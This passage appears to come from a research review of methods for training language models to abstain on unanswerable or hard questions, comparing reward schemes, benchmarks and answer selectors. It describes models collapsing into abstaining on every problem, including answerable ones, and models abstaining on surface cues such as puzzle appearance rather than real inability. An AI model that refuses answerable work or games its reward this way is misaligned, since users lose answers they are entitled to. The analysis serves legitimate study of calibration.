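Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning gave the highest d′ in the table, but only 13% of its abstentions came with a correct explanation, compared with 81% for Abstain-R1. The model may have learned to rely on cues that something was wrong without working out what. It may instead have found the gap but never learned to describe it, because the reward for explanations was hard to get. In a sample of 174 explanations of SUM problems, the small judge used in training rejected 94 of the 153 that a stronger judge, o4-mini, accepted.

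This result also makes it harder to use explanations to test whether a model recognises that a question is unanswerable. A model can distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well while almost never identifying the defect, and fine-tuning on written explanations can greatly improve the second ability without improving the first. Removing the reward for explanations had a modest effect. The model still abstained with a correct explanation on 50.2% of the unanswerable questions, about five points fewer than Abstain-R1.

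Training on unanswerable questions also lowered accuracy on answerable ones. A variant trained only on answerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy on them, about ten points above Abstain-R1, but it abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions.

### How far the training carries over

The strongest sign of a new ability in Liang and colleagues' results is in mathematics, where hits rose and false abstentions fell. Lowering the threshold for abstaining would have increased both. The next table compares these results with those for general knowledge and for Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in training.

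| Questions | Hits, untrained → Abstain-R1 | False abstentions, untrained → Abstain-R1 | d′, untrained → Abstain-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.4% → 68.6% | 4.5% → 0.4% | 0.17 → 3.14 |
| World knowledge | 20.5% → 58.5% | 21.5% → 39.0% | −0.03 → 0.49 |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% | 0.50 → 0.71 |

The mathematics questions closely resembled the training data. They included the SUM test set and problems from UMWP, which had also supplied 1,000 answerable and unanswerable examples for fine-tuning. The model may therefore have learned to spot the kinds of edit that make a problem unanswerable, which is also a risk with probes trained on SUM. Liang and colleagues do not report the five-example prompt's results by subject, so it is unclear how much of the rise in mathematics a prompt could have produced. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model in the same family already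 had a d′ of about 2.3 on these questions, so training may have taught the smaller model to make a distinction that somewhat larger models make without that training.

On Abstain-QA the improvement was much smaller. The benchmark's questions cover Carnatic music, academic subjects and facts about lesser-known people and things, so they mostly test a model's knowledge rather than its ability to notice a missing premise. The small gain suggests that learning to check the premises of mathematics problems does little to help a model judge the limits of its knowledge. It also makes the 94% on SelfAware in Shi and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret without data on false abstentions. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model refused 82.3% of the same questions, though it discriminated poorly elsewhere.

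Testing a model on a different kind of missing information than it was trained on would better show whether training teaches a general check. Researchers could train a model only on SUM problems with a deleted fact, then test it on problems with a vague fact, such as "some positive integers" in place of the integers from 1 to 2015. They would also test it on the original problems to measure false abstentions. The SUM test scores do not measure this kind of transfer, because the training data contained the same five types of alteration as the test.

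Judge-Then-Solve partly tests whether a model that learns to recognise underdetermined problems in one subject can do so in another. Its training questions were mainly mathematical, and its evaluation included medical cases that lacked symptoms or test results. Separate hit and false-abstention rates for the medical cases would show whether the skill transferred, but the main results combine these cases with questions from the training collection.

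### True, false or unknown

Logic problems labelled true, false or unknown avoid some of these difficulties. In the complete race puzzle, "Ana finished before Dev" is true and "Dev finished before Ana" is false. Without the middle premise, both are unknown. A program can find the correct label by checking all 24 finishing orders, so nobody has to judge whether an edited competition problem still has an answer. Researchers can also vary the number of premises independently of the label, which makes superficial cues easier to rule out.

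*VeriLogic* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to problems of this kind. Each consists of facts and rules in ordinary language, a statement to assess, and the label True, False or Unknown. The method sets out a line of reasoning for each label. It also translates the problem into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that the lines of reasoning for True and False have a formal statement to prove.

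The reasoning for Unknown has no proof target and only has to explain why the information supports neither of the other two conclusions. Verification is therefore weakest on the label that matters most for abstention. A model could learn to choose Unknown whenever its search for a proof fails, and would then mistake problems that need long derivations for problems with missing premises.

Many such problems allow a formal check of the answer "Unknown" if the model must supply two situations that fit the premises but give opposite answers. Rewarding such pairs would directly reinforce the search for them. At first, the model would probably earn this reward much less often than a reward for the word "Unknown", so it might need fine-tuning on examples beforehand.

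A model that always chose Unknown would have a perfect hit rate, but its false abstentions would show up on problems with the other two labels. Results from such training would be most useful if they included a comparison of the base and trained models on longer chains of premises than those used in training.

### Abstention rewards that depend on difficulty

Training can also raise abstention on underdetermined problems when the training data contains none. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 factual questions that all had answers, though the models did not know many of them. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so abstaining scored better on average when the chance of being right was below 50%.

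Their method then adjusts each abstention's advantage, the number that determines how strongly the update reinforces it, according to how often the model's attempted answers to the same question were correct. If p̂ is the share that were correct, the method adds 1 − 2p̂. For example, if two of eight responses abstain and one of the other six is correct, p̂ is 1/6 and each abstention's advantage rises by about 0.67. If five of the six are correct, it falls by the same amount.

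Pan and colleagues add this number after comparing the rewards within the group. When they added it to the reward instead, it raised the group average on hard questions, which weakened the credit for rare correct answers. Average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the fixed rewards.

On UMWP, where the unanswerable problems lack information, the adjustment made little difference to recall (the hit rate) or precision.

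| Training method | Llama: recall (%) | Llama: precision (%) | Qwen: recall (%) | Qwen: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised "I don't know" labels | 60.7 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 65.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 88.8 |
| TIAR | 63.8 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |

If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable problems, TIAR's false-abstention rate was about 0.6% for Llama and 10% for Qwen, which gives d′ values of about 2.9 and 3.3. Qwen's much higher recall is therefore due in large part to a lower threshold for abstaining, although it also told answerable from unanswerable problems somewhat better.

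The starting model mattered more than the training method, which suggests that much of the behaviour was present before training. Pan and colleagues give no results for the untrained models, so the size of any improvement from training is unknown. With Llama, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the fixed rewards on 17 of 31 AbstentionBench datasets, which is close to what chance would produce. Each method had only one training run.

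The reward in this experiment depends on whether an answer is wrong, not why, so high recall on UMWP does not show that the models learned to distinguish problems with missing information from difficult ones.

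## Training models to decline problems they cannot solve

In some training, every problem has an answer, and the model has to judge its own chance of finding it. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, with λ set by the developer. As with penalties stated in a prompt, the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 83% for 5 and 95% for 20. Some experiments use other rewards, and the threshold is then (A − W)/(C − W), where C is the reward for a correct answer, A for an abstention and W for a wrong answer.

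Group-based training does not need labels for the problems a model should decline, because it compares the reward for abstaining with the model's average reward on the same problem. Suppose λ is 1, so a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 0. If two of eight responses abstain, one is right and five are wrong, the average reward is −0.5. The abstentions are 0.5 above average, so they become more likely. If five are right and one is wrong instead, the average is 0.5 and the abstentions become less likely.

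*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on factual questions with this three-valued reward and with one that only marked responses right or wrong. The right-or-wrong reward soon reduced abstention almost to zero, while the three-valued reward preserved it. The paper describes every group with at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention, which is too broad, because a group with one right and five wrong answers still encourages it under the three-valued reward.

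### Knights and knaves

Mohamadi and colleagues found that frontier models mostly ignored penalties stated in a prompt, so they put the penalty into the training reward instead, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle gives statements by five to seven people, and the model has to work out who is which. The researchers labelled about a third of the puzzles "hard" because of their nested conditionals and "if and only if" statements, but did not show the model these labels.

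| Penalty λ | Confidence needed | Abstains, easy puzzles | Abstains, hard puzzles | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | near 0% | near 0% | about 15% |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50–83% | 5–10% | 60–95% | below 2% |
| 10 | 91% | about 10% | above 95% | below 1% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% | 100% | none |

These rates are approximate, and some of the published figures conflict. In a later test, the model trained with a penalty of 1 was right on 77.5% of puzzles, abstained on 19.5% and was wrong on the other 3%. But according to one figure caption in the appendix, abstention was near zero for every penalty up to 5.

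The model did not abstain at random. Without a penalty, 84% of its answers were correct. With penalties of 1 and 2, accuracy on the puzzles it answered rose to between 95% and 99%, whereas declining puzzles at random would have left accuracy unchanged.

The collapse at a penalty of 20 follows from the incentives. The model trained without a penalty was wrong on about 16% of puzzles, so at this penalty it would have averaged −2.36 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for always abstaining. The run with a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed too. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles reached about 97% at step 80, then fell to about 10%, presumably because the model still sampled enough correct answers to reinforce answering.

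### Ability or visible difficulty

A model could achieve much of this without judging its own ability, because the hard puzzles are recognisable by their nested conditionals. The prompt also included an instruction to abstain if a problem "seems too complex/contradictory". Initially, 90% of responses to hard puzzles ran past the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 25% for easy ones, and a response cut off at the limit received 1.5 times the penalty. The model therefore had a strong incentive to learn not to attempt puzzles with nested conditionals.

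Some hard puzzles may also be ambiguous. In the published example, one inhabitant's statement has the form "if P if and only if Q then R if and only if S". This can mean that if P and Q have the same truth value, then so do R and S. It can also mean that S is true exactly when "if P and Q have the same truth value, then R" is true. The published solution fits the first reading but not the second, so a careful solver could hesitate for reasons unrelated to ability.

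The model did more than sort puzzles into easy and hard. If it had answered only the easy ones, it could have solved at most about 67% of the test. With a penalty of 1 it solved 77.5%, so it must have solved almost a third of the hard puzzles. Finer visible features, such as the number of inhabitants or the length of their statements, could still have guided which puzzles it chose to answer.

Mohamadi and colleagues also asked the same model again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About 80% of the additional answers were correct, compared with about 96% of first-attempt answers. The puzzles the model declined were therefore harder for it, but it could solve most of them when asked again. On an underdetermined problem, the same procedure would only give the model more chances to produce an unsupported answer.

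To test whether a model declines puzzles because it cannot solve them or because of how they look, researchers could match puzzles by length and structure, force the model to answer all of them, and check whether it is less accurate on those it had declined. If it were equally accurate on the declined puzzles and the rest, its abstentions would reflect only the puzzles' appearance.

Models' written reasoning provides some evidence that they use signs from their own attempts to decide when to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes training on mathematics problems with rewards of 1 for success, c for abstaining and 0 for an error, so abstaining gives a higher expected reward when the chance of success is below c. In one problem about drawing marbles, the model derived that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3. It recognised that this was impossible, failed to find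 its mistake and declined to answer. It could not have seen this sign in the question. In other examples, however, the model only remarked that the problem was complex or that it had already spent a lot of time on it, and the researchers chose the examples as illustrations.

On problems from the AIME competition, a model based on Qwen3-4B-Base made errors on 79.1% of attempts when the prompt told it always to answer, and on 8.9% when the prompt told it to avoid guessing. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If it never abstained under the first prompt, that was a fall from 20.9% to 17.8%, and its accuracy on the problems it answered rose from 21% to 67%. The model thus selected strongly for problems it could solve, but its accuracy was still below the minimum 80% confidence called for by the value of c in the second prompt.

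The training objective may partly explain this shortfall. Ordinary reinforcement learning with c set to 0.4 made the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstain on every training problem, because the updates shrink as one outcome becomes almost certain. To prevent this, the researchers maximised

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E),

where S is the probability of success and E the probability of an error. Since log S falls without limit as S approaches zero, the model always has a reason to keep trying. With this objective, the smaller model succeeded on 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

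The objective also makes the threshold for abstaining gradual. If the model solves a problem with a fixed probability q whenever it answers, the best policy under this objective abstains with probability (c − q)/(1 − q) when q is below c, and never abstains otherwise. When c is 0.8 and q is 0.2, it abstains 75% of the time, whereas the policy with the highest average reward would always abstain. A model that has learned this objective perfectly will therefore still attempt some problems it is likely to get wrong.

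### Rewards for abstaining and supervised starts

The size of the reward for abstaining can matter more than a model's knowledge. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. The next table shows their results on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Accuracy, calculated from the published rates, covers only the questions the model answered.

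| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite-3.3-2B: abstains | Granite-3.3-2B: accuracy | Qwen-3-4B: abstains | Qwen-3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 50% | 6.5% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 71% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | none answered | 41% | 82% |

Granite would get about half of these questions right if it answered them all, so its abstention rate jumps when the threshold reaches 50%. Qwen is more accurate, and its abstention rate changes more gradually. Its accuracy of 82% at the highest reward suggests it declined many of the questions it would have got wrong. The test had only about 100 questions, though, and Granite's 71% accuracy is based on about 21 answers.

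On MATH, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, reinforcement learning alone produced no abstentions. Before training, Granite had abstained in only 0.03% of its responses, even though the prompt allowed it. At that rate, about 8,000 training questions with eight responses each would yield about 19 abstentions. Jha and colleagues attribute the result to insufficient exploration. That explanation also fits the finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed to learn from a small share of underdetermined problems.

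They tried to solve this by first fine-tuning the model on data in which "I don't know" replaced the correct answer to a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning, Granite abstained on 39% of the MATH problems. The random labels contain no information about which questions the model can answer, so Granite had to learn this during reinforcement learning or know it already.

There is little sign that the supervised start taught the model to recognise which problems it could not solve. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it lowered correct answers from 66% to 35% and wrong answers from 34% to 26%, and the model declined the remaining 39% of problems. If the model trained without the supervised start had declined 39% of problems at random, it would have been right on about 40% and wrong on about 21%, which is better on both counts. Jha and colleagues present the method more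 favourably because they compare it with the untrained model. Relative to that model, the method halved wrong answers and lowered correct ones by about 11 percentage points.

Results were even worse when the supervised stage used more informative examples, with "I don't know" replacing the correct answers to questions that Granite had got wrong. The final model answered 21% of the MATH problems correctly and 34% incorrectly, and abstained on 44%. Jha and colleagues suspect that this version learned to abstain too often in the supervised stage, where its abstention rate reached about 60%, and never recovered. Supervised training before reinforcement learning can make abstentions common enough to reinforce, but these results do not show that it helps a model choose when to abstain.

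### Training the model or checking its answers

On factual questions, a model usually cannot work out an answer it doesn't know, so its confidence matters more. Wei and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retrieved documents and tested it on CRAG, a factual benchmark.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
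| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The model trained with three reward values gave fewer correct answers and about half as many wrong ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that training improved its ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they found that the untrained model also made fewer errors and abstained more often when they took the majority response from more samples. Its samples therefore already contained information about its reliability, and training may have taught it to use that information in a single response.

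The gains did not extend to every benchmark. Wei and colleagues score a model by its share of correct answers minus its share of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores zero. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, both of their models scored below zero after training, with and without retrieved documents.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared reinforcement learning with a separate check on a model's answers. They used Qwen3-14B and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The prompt stated a confidence threshold τ. A correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeded τ. They tested thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning.

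Terven and colleagues tried four versions of reinforcement learning, which differed in group size, the range of thresholds shown for each question, and whether the reward depended on the stated threshold. None of these changes gave a consistent gain. The last change raised the average score in two of three runs and lowered it in the third. Each run used only 504 questions, and they stress that their results do not rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning.

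All four trained models abstained more selectively than the untrained model with the same prompt. The untrained model answered 79.4% of questions on average across the two thresholds and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. The best of the four trained models answered 27.6% of questions and got 22.1% of those answers wrong. However, filtering the untrained model's answers by its own confidence score gave a similar result, leaving 20.2% of questions answered, with 23.0% of those answers wrong. The training may therefore have used little information that the model did not already have.

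Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% also reduced the share of questions the trained models answered by only about two percentage points. One reason may be that the threshold often cancels out of the update. If all eight responses to a question are answers, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the differences between rewards stay the same. The threshold can affect what the model learns only when the eight responses include both answers and abstentions.

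As a separate check, Terven and colleagues trained a selector, an adapted copy of Qwen3-14B, on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict whether each was correct. The original model still wrote the answers, but the system showed only those with a high enough predicted probability of being correct. Compared with the confidence filter, the selector raised the average share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

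The filter used a score z, the difference between the model's tendencies to say "True" and "False" when asked whether its answer was correct. The selector might have done better only because it had seen 8,000 labelled answers. To test this, Terven and colleagues used the same labels to fit a control, αz + β, which could only rescale the original score. If α is positive, rescaling, like a common shift, can change how many answers pass the threshold but not their order.

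The control performed like the original filter, with an AUROC of 0.779 for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The selector's AUROC was 0.852, so it must have used information about the question and answer that the single score did not contain. At the 65% threshold, the filter and the selector answered about the same share of questions, 40% and 41%, but 23.0% of the filter's answers were wrong, compared with 16.2% of the selector's. A lower threshold for answering could not have produced this gap.

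On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, the selector ranked answers better than the original score did (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.648), but it averaged −0.012 points, below the zero it would have earned by always abstaining. At the 65% threshold, 45.7% of its answers were wrong, and any error rate above 35% loses points. Terven and colleagues had fitted its probabilities to TriviaQA and did not adjust them for NQ-Open, so the probabilities could be too high even though the selector ranked the new answers fairly well.

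Strict grading may explain part of this failure. The grading program accepted only answers that matched a reference, and a human review of a sample found that it had marked many valid answers wrong. With the reviewed labels corrected, the selector's score on NQ-Open was −0.004, and the uncertainty range included zero.

### From hard problems to underdetermined ones

Together, these experiments show that outcome rewards can teach a model to abstain selectively without labels for the problems it should decline. Training can therefore change the habit of always answering, and a model can learn to use signs that it is likely to be wrong. In principle, that would be enough for underdetermined problems too, because no definite answer to them is correct and a model that could perfectly estimate its chance of being right would always decline.

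But the signs of difficulty that a model learns to recognise in hard problems may be missing from underdetermined ones. A hard problem can lead to contradictory results, very long reasoning or different answers on different attempts. The shortened race puzzle is brief, and a model could confidently answer "yes" on every attempt. During training on complete puzzles, a model never loses reward for overlooking a second order that fits the premises, because only one order fits them.

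*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* tests transfer most directly. The researchers took a model trained only on mathematics problems and tested it on AbstentionBench, where 13 of the 20 datasets concern missing context. The model's average F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the prompts became more cautious. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 0.590.

This is weak evidence that the model recognised missing information. About 45% of the sampled questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on every question would have an F1 of about 0.62 if the datasets were pooled. Most of the rise could therefore come from the model abstaining more readily. The comparison with the other model is also uneven, because the researchers looked for an exact phrase in one model's responses and used a language model to judge the other's.

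Knights and knaves puzzles would allow a cleaner test. If an island has two inhabitants and each says the other is a knave, either could be the knight, so the puzzle is underdetermined, yet it looks easier than any puzzle in the training set. Even with seven inhabitants, there are only 128 combinations of knights and knaves, so a program can check them all. Researchers could therefore build short and long puzzles, with and without a unique solution, and test a model trained only on puzzles that have one. If the model had learned only to judge its own chances, it would probably decline the long puzzles that have a unique solution and answer the short ones that don't.
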